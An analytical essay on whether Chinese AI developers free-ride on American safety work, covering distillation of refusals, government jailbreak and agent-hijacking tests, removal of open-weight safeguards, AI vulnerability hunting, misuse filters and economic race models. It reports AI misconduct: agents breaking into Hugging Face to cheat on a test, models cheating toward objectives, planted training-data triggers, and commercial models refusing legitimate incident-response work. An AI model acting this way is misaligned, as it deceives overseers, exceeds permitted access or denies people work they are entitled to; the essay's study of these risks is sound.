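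### Copying safety on purpose

Developers can also distil refusals deliberately. In one experiment, *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student models learned the teacher's safety behavior but not its habit of refusing harmless requests. A developer that wanted a safer model could therefore use a very crude teacher.

The results depend on which teacher the developer chooses. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students trained on a safer model's reasoning were still less safe than the teacher, and that a bigger or more capable teacher didn't reliably close the gap. A poor choice of teacher could also reduce the student's general usefulness, which fell by about half in one 14-billion-parameter student trained on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

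China Unicom's researchers used a more ordinary remedy, training R1 and its six distilled models on about 50,000 examples, some about safety and some to maintain the models' reasoning ability. The distilled models ended up safer on average than the original Qwen and Llama models, and their scores on mathematics, science and coding tests changed by at most about five points. In this case, restoring the safety lost in copying took about a sixteenth as many examples as DeepSeek had used for distillation, but somebody had to notice the loss and decide to repair it.

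### The claim that copiers strip safeguards

Anthropic said in February 2026 that "Illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", but two sentences later it said more cautiously that such models are unlikely to retain them. Its evidence covers who collected Claude's answers, how many they collected and what they asked about. The company matched network addresses, payment methods and details of the requests to particular laboratories, which is relevant to whether distillation took place. It gave no results from safety tests of the resulting models.

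Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, went further in his April memo, writing that distillation campaigns allow foreign actors "to deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted by ASIS International. He was describing what distillation makes possible and didn't identify a developer that had done it. The Decoder notes that he named no Chinese models.

He may not have meant only protection against dangerous uses, either. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also said the campaigns could remove guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The Decoder interprets neutrality here as the Trump administration's own political messaging. A model could lose that kind of guardrail and still refuse to help with a nerve agent.

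The memo also suggests that safeguards could go missing by accident. Asia Times quotes Kratsios as saying that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". If distillation copies a teacher model's abilities incompletely, it may well copy its refusals incompletely too. The experiments on distilled models show that this can happen even when nobody is trying to remove the refusals.

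A training file with the safety examples removed would not quite prove that a developer had deliberately stripped out a model's safeguards, since copiers discard refusals for the same reason they discard wrong answers. Internal instructions to weaken refusals would be stronger evidence, as would versions of the model from before and after that step. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has published any such evidence.

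Anthropic reported one case in which a developer seemed to be choosing a model's values. DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model to add restrictions that Beijing wanted. The case shows that distillation can be selective, but not that DeepSeek removed protections against misuse.

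Other writers have repeated the claim that copied models lose the original's safeguards, without testing it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues for sanctions and warns that capabilities "stripped of safety and security constraints" are flowing to the Chinese military. It also acknowledges that the debate over distillation has so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted. A bill before Congress would require the government to report on the methods and security consequences of distillation campaigns, which might produce independent evidence.

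How American companies might respond depends on whether a developer deliberately removed a model's safeguards or failed to copy them. A developer that failed to copy them might welcome a published method for adding them back, but one that removed them deliberately would have no use for it.

### How Chinese models perform in safety tests

The most damaging results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as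 those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task.

CAISI had reasons to want such a result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary responsible for CAISI, announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". This may have influenced which tests CAISI ran and how it presented them, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 94% and 8%.

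By the following summer the evidence was more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly available attacks on agents hijacked it. Attacks that CAISI tailored to each model worked better against GLM-5.2 than against closed American models, but worse than against other open models.

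GLM-5.2 complied much more often when a request didn't sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and the model refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured how readily the models answered these questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

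The comparison reflects filters as well as how well each company trained its model. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters. This is a fair comparison of what a user can get from each, because people who download a model can run it without filters. CAISI acknowledges that the comparison could understate how safe Z.ai's own service is.

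The evidence on other recent models is thinner. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) covered only its capabilities and cost. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The institutes had turned off the American models' filters to measure their full abilities, so the test can't show whose safeguards were better.

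It did show that K3 has some ability worth guarding. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at building attacks, possibly because American models refuse many such requests and so leave a copied model without good answers to train on. Those refusals would then limit what the copied model can do, even if they don't teach it to refuse. A shortage of chips or less interest in the subject could also explain the weakness.

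None of these tests was designed to find out where a model's safeguards came from. A poor result could mean that caution was lost in copying, or that the developer did little safety training of its own.

Refusing malicious users is also only part of safety. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tested sometimes cheated to achieve its objective. It argues that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it should be governed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so a student model that perfectly copied an American model's behavior could inherit its faults too.

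### Removing safeguards from open weights

Even a well-trained open model can lose its protections after release. Its refusal behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy can change it. Further training on harmless material can weaken refusals by accident. People also alter open models to suppress refusals, which practitioners call "abliteration". According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism found poor results for both closed and open models, but the altered open models had almost no guardrails left.

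CAISI tested what users could get from open models through prompts alone, not what they could get from models whose trained safeguards had been removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse open models. Filters also offer little protection against a determined user, who can run the model on their own servers without them.

Even if distillation copied Claude's refusals perfectly, they would offer limited protection once a Chinese developer released the model's weights. They would still protect people who used the model as supplied and stop attackers who lacked the skill or hardware to alter it, but they would do much less against a capable group that wanted to remove them. The same is true of the open models that American companies release.

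Freedom from a developer's restrictions also has legitimate uses. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate the July break-in after commercial American models refused, because of their safety restrictions, to analyse some of the malicious code. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Whoever runs an open model decides which of those protections to use.

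## Free-riding on security research

Security research includes several kinds of work that differ in who benefits. Fixing flaws in widely shared software protects almost everyone who runs it, including people in China. A filter against misuse works only on the service that runs it, though other companies can copy the design. Guarding a model's weights mainly benefits their owner, and a follower gains when the owner guards them poorly.

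### Shared software fixes

Much of the world's computing depends on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. When a project's maintainers, the people who look after it, publish a fix (a patch) for a security flaw, anyone can install it for free, which makes a patch very close to a textbook public good.

In 2026 American companies began using AI to find such flaws in bulk. The best-known effort started in April, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept off general sale because it was so good at hacking. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security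 groups. Mythos had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenAI started similar programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

Access to Mythos widened during the year, with interruptions. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Washington blocked the model over safety later that month, then let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms a fortnight later. Since October, vetted security teams anywhere in the programme have been able to apply for one of three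 levels of access. China has had no access, and The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese officials resent this.

A Chinese bank therefore can't have Mythos check its own programs, but it does get the patches to the shared code those programs rely on. Even the domestic software that Beijing promotes as a replacement for foreign products benefits from these patches. A Chinese commentary reposted as *China is terrified of Anthropic's Mythos* points out that such software draws heavily on the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and on foreign cryptographic libraries.

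The amount of protection this has provided so far is disputed. Anthropic's scans of open-source projects have produced far more suspected flaws than patches. The figures for May come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and those for November come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
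| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws by November. Some reports went to them directly, without outside review. Even the confirmed flaws may be less serious than Mythos rated them. Help Net Security found that Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 with independent ratings. It rated one flaw critical, although an attacker would need privileged internal credentials to exploit it.

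Anthropic's partners have found many more flaws than this, mostly out of public view. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports the company's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic believes the true figure is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. Outsiders can't check either number. Chinese customers who run commercial products with these flaws would also get the fixes through ordinary updates.

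*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the dashboard's figure for the same date. The dashboard includes fixes that maintainers released without a public advisory, which may explain some of the difference. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. That could mean the flaws weren't very useful to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time.

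Searching for flaws is much like a best-shot good, because the second person to find a flaw adds nothing. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. VulnCheck counts about 1,650 duplicates among Anthropic's findings. If Chinese researchers left the search of the Linux kernel to Mythos, they would be free-riding, but they would also spare the maintainers some duplicate reports.

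Checking reports and writing patches is different, because each additional person helps. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that it used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, according to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). A Chinese company that depends on OpenSSL and would pay an engineer to work on it if others didn't is free-riding in the strict sense, as is an American company that does the same.

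### What a published fix gives away

Attackers can compare the code before and after a patch to work out what flaw was fixed and how to attack machines that still run the old version. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, warned in testimony to a congressional commission on China that AI shortens this work (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He pointed out that many organisations are slow to install patches because they can't easily shut their systems down, or because a faulty update might crash them.

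Suppose a user takes d days to install a patch and an attacker takes a days to turn it into a working attack. The user is then exposed to that attack for:

days exposed = max(0, d − a)

If d is 45 and a is 30, the user is exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts a to one day and d stays at 45, the exposure rises to 44 days. This is a realistic worry. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic needed under a day and less than $2,000 of computing to turn a known flaw in the Linux kernel into an attack that gave full control of a machine.

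Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally wait 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The delay slows less skilled attackers, but it can't hide a patch to public code. For unpatched flaws, Anthropic publishes only a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company later prove what it knew and when, without revealing the flaw.

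Chinese hackers can therefore use American patches to attack American organisations that update slowly, and Chinese organisations can use the same patches to protect themselves. Lohn worries that an American lead in finding flaws, and even in fixing them, could inadvertently give adversaries many hacking tools. Keeping the patches secret would be worse, because American users need them too.

A Chinese rule that took effect in September 2021 limits the security research that China shares in return. Companies must report flaws in their own network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rule also restricts publication before a fix exists and forbids sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

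A Chinese engineer who finds a flaw in American software may still tell the company or project responsible. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division told the developers of Log4j, an open-source component used in a huge number of programs, about a severe flaw. People everywhere benefited from the warning. But Chinese media reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

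The rule can give the Chinese state early notice of flaws that the rest of the world hasn't patched, though it doesn't stop China from contributing fixes. Microsoft judged in 2022 that a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the rule. The timing is consistent with that judgment but doesn't show that any particular attack used a flaw from a mandatory report. The rule also keeps Chinese researchers from joining a foreign group that pools unpublished flaws, unless the group's members make the affected product.

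Chinese commentators have a similar fear about America. *China is terrified of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a scenario in which an adversary uses AI to find hundreds of flaws in the open-source code that China relies on, then saves them for use in a crisis. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up fixes. Its planned clearinghouse covers open-source software and American critical infrastructure. The Department of Defense is among the agencies expected to take part, which could give Beijing a reason for suspicion.

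### Filters against misuse

In January 2025 Anthropic researchers published Constitutional Classifiers, a method for training misuse filters from written rules. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, allowing recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then generated many sample requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and reworded these samples to resemble known jailbreaks, and used the results to train two classifiers.

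One classifier reads the customer's request. The other reads the main model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. Each produces an estimate, p, of how likely the text is to be forbidden, and the service applies a simple test:

block if p > t

Lowering the threshold t blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. When the company discovers a new danger, it can change the written rules, generate new samples and retrain the classifiers, which is much quicker than asking people to label thousands of examples.

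Invited testers attacked an early version for more than 3,000 hours, and none found a single technique that got past it on every question. But this version refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. The researchers then tested a revised version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary customers' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

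A follower that reads the paper can skip the impractical early version, but it still has to write its own rules, train the classifiers and run them on every request. A service with 10,000 chips would need roughly 2,400 more to absorb a 23.7% increase, which is a lot for a Chinese company that can't get enough chips to train its models. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that runs a light check on most traffic and a more thorough one only on suspicious exchanges, which it estimated would add about 1% to computing, or 100 chips for the same service. Publishing the more efficient design makes it easier for a follower to run its own filters and removes one excuse for not doing so, but anyone who downloads the follower's weights could still run the model without the filters.

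Requests about hacking are harder to filter than requests about nerve agents because defenders and criminals ask for many of the same things. A security team may need to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, or to examine malicious code to remove it. Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It has since relied partly on checking who its customers are. According to CNA, Anthropic gives its least restricted level of access to a small group of organisations, vetted jointly with the US government, that are authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control.

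A Chinese developer could copy the idea of vetting customers, but it would have to check them itself, without the American government's information. Vetting also leaves gaps. Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who says some companies give defensive researchers special access but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Those academics can use open models instead.

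### Protecting weights and trade secrets

Research on protecting weights benefits other companies only if they adopt the protections. A company that does adopt them makes its own work harder to steal. Companies that release their weights, as most of the Chinese ones do, have less to guard, though they may still want to protect unfinished models and their training methods.

A follower therefore gains most when a leader's security is weak. Lohn says that many American AI developers are relatively new companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and that they make money by giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. He also thinks China has a growing incentive to steal American models. The best ones now offer an advantage in cyber operations, and China can't buy access to Mythos, so it could only find out what Mythos can do by stealing it.

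The programmes for fixing software give thieves another target. In November, Anthropic held a backlog of nearly 33,000 suspected flaws that it had not reported to maintainers. Some are false alarms or duplicates, but the rest are a list of ways into widely used software, including software in China. In April, Lohn had already identified the companies' backlogs as a temptation for thieves. Anyone who stole the list would know about the flaws before defenders did, so the security of shared software depends partly on Anthropic keeping the list secure.

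AI may also make practical experience easier to steal. Lohn explains that stolen blueprints for an advanced chip-making machine aren't enough to keep one running, because that takes decades of experience that engineers carry in their heads. As companies prepare their work for AI agents, they write more of this kind of experience down in files that software can read. A previously unwritten procedure for investigating a misbehaving model might then be as easy to steal as any other document.

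The clearest decided case involves an insider. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into a supercomputer. While working at Google, he had negotiated a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founded another. To convict him of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government or an entity it controlled.

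Ding's documents concerned the machinery for training large models, not methods for making them safe, so they could help a Chinese developer build a stronger model but not control it. The case shows that American courts can punish this kind of theft when the thief is in America. They may have less power over distillation. Lohn told the commission it was unclear whether distillation broke American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage.

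He also argued that developers should have to show they can protect their technology before they receive public support, such as help building data centres. Otherwise Americans would be giving up energy, water and money for research that China could steal. Because this would be theft, it is free-riding only in the everyday sense.

### Chinese fears of American models

Chinese companies have their own security reasons not to depend on American AI. Lohn notes that Beijing's internet controls block American AI services, which the American companies don't offer in China anyway. He thinks the Party worries that a foreign supplier could cut China off in a crisis or tamper with a model, either by building in its own worldview or by planting a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior.

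Research has made the second fear more plausible. Lohn cites American studies in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger. He adds that Chinese readers of source code leaked from Anthropic would have noticed a routine for poisoning models that try to copy Claude. Americans are suspicious of Chinese models too. Lohn mentions a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, which found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when the prompt said it was for Tibetans or Uyghurs.

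The Chinese had a more concrete grievance about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?*, Anthropic quietly added code to the tool's April 2026 release to identify Chinese users. When people discovered the code, Anthropic said it was meant to prevent distillation and promised to remove it. Alibaba ordered its employees to delete all Claude software from their computers.

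A Chinese government vulnerability database then told companies to check for the affected versions and update or uninstall them. It warned that the tool could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent, as All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* reports. Anthropic disputes that the code was a backdoor, but it did identify users without telling them, and a company worried about foreign surveillance could reasonably object.

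Chinese officials have a different worry about Mythos, which The Next Web says they see as a possible offensive weapon. American patches won't remove that fear, because the officials can't know which flaws the Americans have kept to themselves. This gives China a reason to develop similar tools, contrary to the premise that Chinese developers do less security work because they can borrow it. Evidence that Chinese spending has risen in response would settle the matter, but the reports describe officials' anxiety and don't cover spending.

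### The Hugging Face investigation

Security help has also gone from China to America. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used a Chinese model to investigate the July 2026 break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruders were OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI, they were looking for information that would help them cheat on a test of their hacking skills.

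To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial services it first tried blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which let it analyze the events without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to another company. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually have taken days.

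This is the harm a filter's false positives can do. The average is only 38 extra refusals in 10,000 requests, but they fall unevenly across customers. Someone asking for a cake recipe will probably never get one, while a security team responding to an attack may get them constantly. The restrictions that stopped the investigators did not apply to the intruder.

GLM-5.2 had some safeguards, since it had refused most plainly malicious requests in the American government's tests. Hugging Face attributed the blocked requests to the commercial providers' safeguards, which did not apply when it ran a model on its own servers. An equally capable American model with open weights might have done just as well. Hugging Face said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial services, and recommended that companies have a capable model ready to run on their own equipment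 before an attack.

Z.ai paid to train the model, and Hugging Face, an American company, used it in an emergency without sharing the cost. This was a spillover from China to America, but probably not free-riding in the strict sense, because Hugging Face was unlikely to have trained a comparable model for the purpose. The incident also exposed a gap that American companies have begun to fill. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access, the most basic of which is for work such as incident response and malware analysis. Security teams still have to apply and pass Anthropic's checks, which is hard to do over a weekend when an attacker is already in the network.

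## Whether free-riding weakens the leader's incentive to invest in safety

The fourth premise is that American developers do less safety work because they gain less from it when Chinese developers use it too. Whether this is true depends on whether a leader loses more in sales to a borrower than it gains from having a safer rival. Evidence that companies have cut safety work isn't enough to establish the premise, since competition alone could explain the cuts.

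### Research spillovers

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private companies will do too little research. Knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so the company that pays for a discovery captures only part of its value and ignores the rest when it sets its budget. In 1984 Michael Spence pointed out that these knowledge spillovers also help the industry as a whole get more from its research spending, because companies that learn from each other don't all have to pay for the same discovery.

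Cristian Trout applies this reasoning to AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. He works for a company that insures AI and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding that the market spends too little on safety. His argument about upfront costs and spillovers is fairly standard, though, and he adds that algorithms spill over more easily than factories or machines. He doesn't think this applies to all safety work. Companies have extensively refined RLHF, which trains models on human preferences, and he regards much of that as routine improvement. He worries that the market will spend too little on research into quite different designs, such as systems that could be mathematically proven safe.

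Losing customers to a Chinese competitor can also weaken a company's incentive to invest in safety research, even if the competitor makes no use of that research. A company recovers the upfront cost of research from its customers, so the research is worth less to it when it has fewer of them. If a cheap Chinese model took a tenth of Anthropic's customers, some of Anthropic's safety research would no longer pay for itself.

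Trout says the evidence from other industries on how much competition matters is too sparse for confident conclusions. One study he cites found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

### A worked example

A small model shows when borrowing would lead a company to do less safety work. The numbers are invented for illustration. A leader chooses an amount of safety work, s, at a cost of s²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. A follower takes up a share, b, of the work. Each unit affects the leader in four ways:

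- It brings in a, from extra sales and avoided incidents.
- It brings in h, from a lower risk of disaster caused by the leader's own systems.
- It brings in b × g, because the follower's systems become less dangerous to the leader.
- It costs b × r, because the improved follower takes some of the leader's sales.

The leader's net gain is therefore:

(a + h + b(g − r)) × s − s²/2

This is largest when the next unit would cost exactly what it brings in:

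s = a + h + b(g − r)

Suppose a is 4 and h is 2, and the follower takes up either none of the work or half of it:

| Case | b | g | r | Safety work chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower borrows nothing | 0 | – | – | 6 |
| Borrowing mostly takes sales | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Borrowing mostly makes the follower safer | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| The follower cuts its own work and ends up no safer | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |

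Borrowing reduces the leader's safety work only when the lost sales (r) outweigh the reduction in danger (g). If g is greater, the leader does more safety work than it would with no borrower, because that work now protects it from the borrower's systems as well as its own.

The last case shows how the fourth premise depends on the third, that Chinese developers do less safety work because they can use American work. Suppose the follower cuts its own safety work by a fraction d of what it borrows. Its systems then become safer by only g(1 − d), and the leader chooses:

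s = a + h + b(g(1 − d) − r)

With g at 3 and r at 1, borrowing strengthens the leader's incentive when d is below two-thirds and weakens it when d is above that. So a follower that adds borrowed methods to its own work, as Chinese developers mostly seem to have done with training methods, can strengthen the leader's incentive. Free-riding in the strict sense weakens it, though a little free-riding may not make the overall effect negative.

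In this model, a company can do less safety work than would be best for everyone without doing less than it would if nobody borrowed. Suppose each unit of safety work in the third case also brings a net benefit of 4 to people outside the company. The best amount for everyone would then be 11, and the leader does only 7, even though borrowing has raised its effort from 6. Arrow's argument supports a subsidy for safety research in this case, but it doesn't show that Chinese borrowing caused the shortfall or that preventing the borrowing would reduce it. Preventing it here would widen the shortfall, because the leader's effort would fall back to 6.

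### Which safety work borrowing discourages

The model's quantities probably vary widely between kinds of safety work. Trout gives "hallucinations", false statements that language models present as fact, as an example of a safety problem that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve. Businesses avoid using unreliable AI for important tasks, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over competitors. This makes a high in the model, but r is high too, because a follower that copied the solution would erase the advantage. Borrowing is most likely to discourage this kind of work.

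Customers also seem to value the subtler polish that comes from careful training. Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, says Western companies are much better than DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot at making models pleasant to use, and that the Chinese products are worse than one would expect from the models behind them. If Chinese companies adopted the same training methods, American companies could lose customers.

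Trout argues that research on preventing rare catastrophes, by contrast, gives a company no clear or reliable advantage, because the dangers are uncertain and customers may never see the difference. That makes *a* low, so a company has little commercial reason to do the research at all. But it also makes *r* low. If Anthropic's research on how a model might evade human control doesn't attract customers to Claude, a Chinese developer won't win customers away by using the same findings. Borrowing is therefore least likely to further discourage the research that a market would most neglect.

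The benefit from a safer follower, g, is hard to judge, but it could be large if one company's accident hurts the whole industry. Trout compares AI with nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators in each country turned against the industry, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. A disaster involving a Chinese model could likewise reduce demand for American models or lead to much stricter rules, so American companies would have a commercial interest in preventing it. But Trout also notes that a shared reputation can itself encourage free-riding, since a careless company benefits from the good name that careful ones have earned.

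Two things make g smaller for Chinese developers in particular. Most of them release their models' weights, so other people can remove any protections the developers borrow. And a follower's models might not be dangerous enough yet for their safety to matter much to the leader. As Chinese models become more capable, the second reason will weaken, and American companies will gain more from Chinese developers using their safety work.

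The leader's concern about its own systems, h, has limits as well. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it might do. A company that could cause $2 trillion of damage but has only $500 billion in assets has less reason to be careful about the other $1.5 trillion. Trout adds that many AI developers are startups spending money quickly, and that falling behind a competitor probably seems a more immediate threat to their survival than a rare disaster. He cites studies of other industries in which companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. Chinese models could similarly affect American safety work by reducing the profits that pay for it. They would do so because they are cheap and capable, whether or not their developers used American safety research.

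Trout proposes making developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would have reason to fund safety research because it would pay for any disaster, and its members would share the cost. An American law could require this of American developers but couldn't easily make DeepSeek contribute, so some of the benefit would still go abroad. But the members would no longer have to worry about giving away research to each other, and American developers currently compete much more closely with each other than with DeepSeek.

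### What race models add

Economists have studied AI competition mainly as a race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model in 2016 in which the value of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that each developer in that model makes a single decision that it can't change later.

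Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers divide computing power between performance and safety. The difference in cost between a safe system and an equally capable unsafe one is known as the safety tax. In their model it appears as θ, which controls how much harder safety becomes as performance improves:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

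safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productively a developer uses its compute for each purpose, and α and β measure how fast the results grow as it adds compute. The odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster equal its safety score. Its chance of winning the race is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling compute for performance doubles performance. If θ is 1.5, a developer that quadruples its compute for both performance and safety lowers its safety score by about 29%, because its more capable system is harder to control. In that case, cheaper chips make everyone less safe. If θ is 0.5, the same increase raises the safety score by about 41%.

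The result most relevant to China is about subsidies. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants, because that developer gets far enough ahead to concentrate on safety. Where the safety tax is high, a subsidy that brings the developers level increases the risk, because both cut corners on safety to win. Distillation works somewhat like a subsidy to the follower's performance. It narrows the gap, which in this model can lead the leader to do less safety work. That supports the view that copying American AI undermines American safety, but the follower is copying capability, not safety work. It can't borrow the leader's safety work in this model because each developer's safety depends on its own spending.

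Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how fast three labs develop AI. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. The lab that reaches the end of this period first has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy all three. Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to accumulate.

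A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by more than a certain amount:

minimum reduction = Nδ + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and δ is how much they discount the future each month. π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. With Gan's values, the formula gives 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. For comparison, a total danger of 1.39 on this scale means a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule bound all three labs, they would accept the delay for a reduction in danger of just 0.0025, because none of them could gain on the others.

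In Gan's scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under a common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. These numbers aren't a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose the strength of the contest so that labs would race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the contest would explain less than half of the difference between racing and a common rule, averaged over the order in which the causes are removed.

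Gan's model fixes each lab's safety work at 5% of its computing power, so it can't show whether borrowing would lead labs to cut that work, but it can show the effect of a new competitor. If a Chinese lab caught up and became the fourth competitor, each lab would demand a reduction of 0.106 before accepting a month's delay, and the labs would spend as much on capability research as the model allows. This effect again comes from the Chinese lab's capability. If each extra lab also adds its own danger, the labs may slow down instead, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

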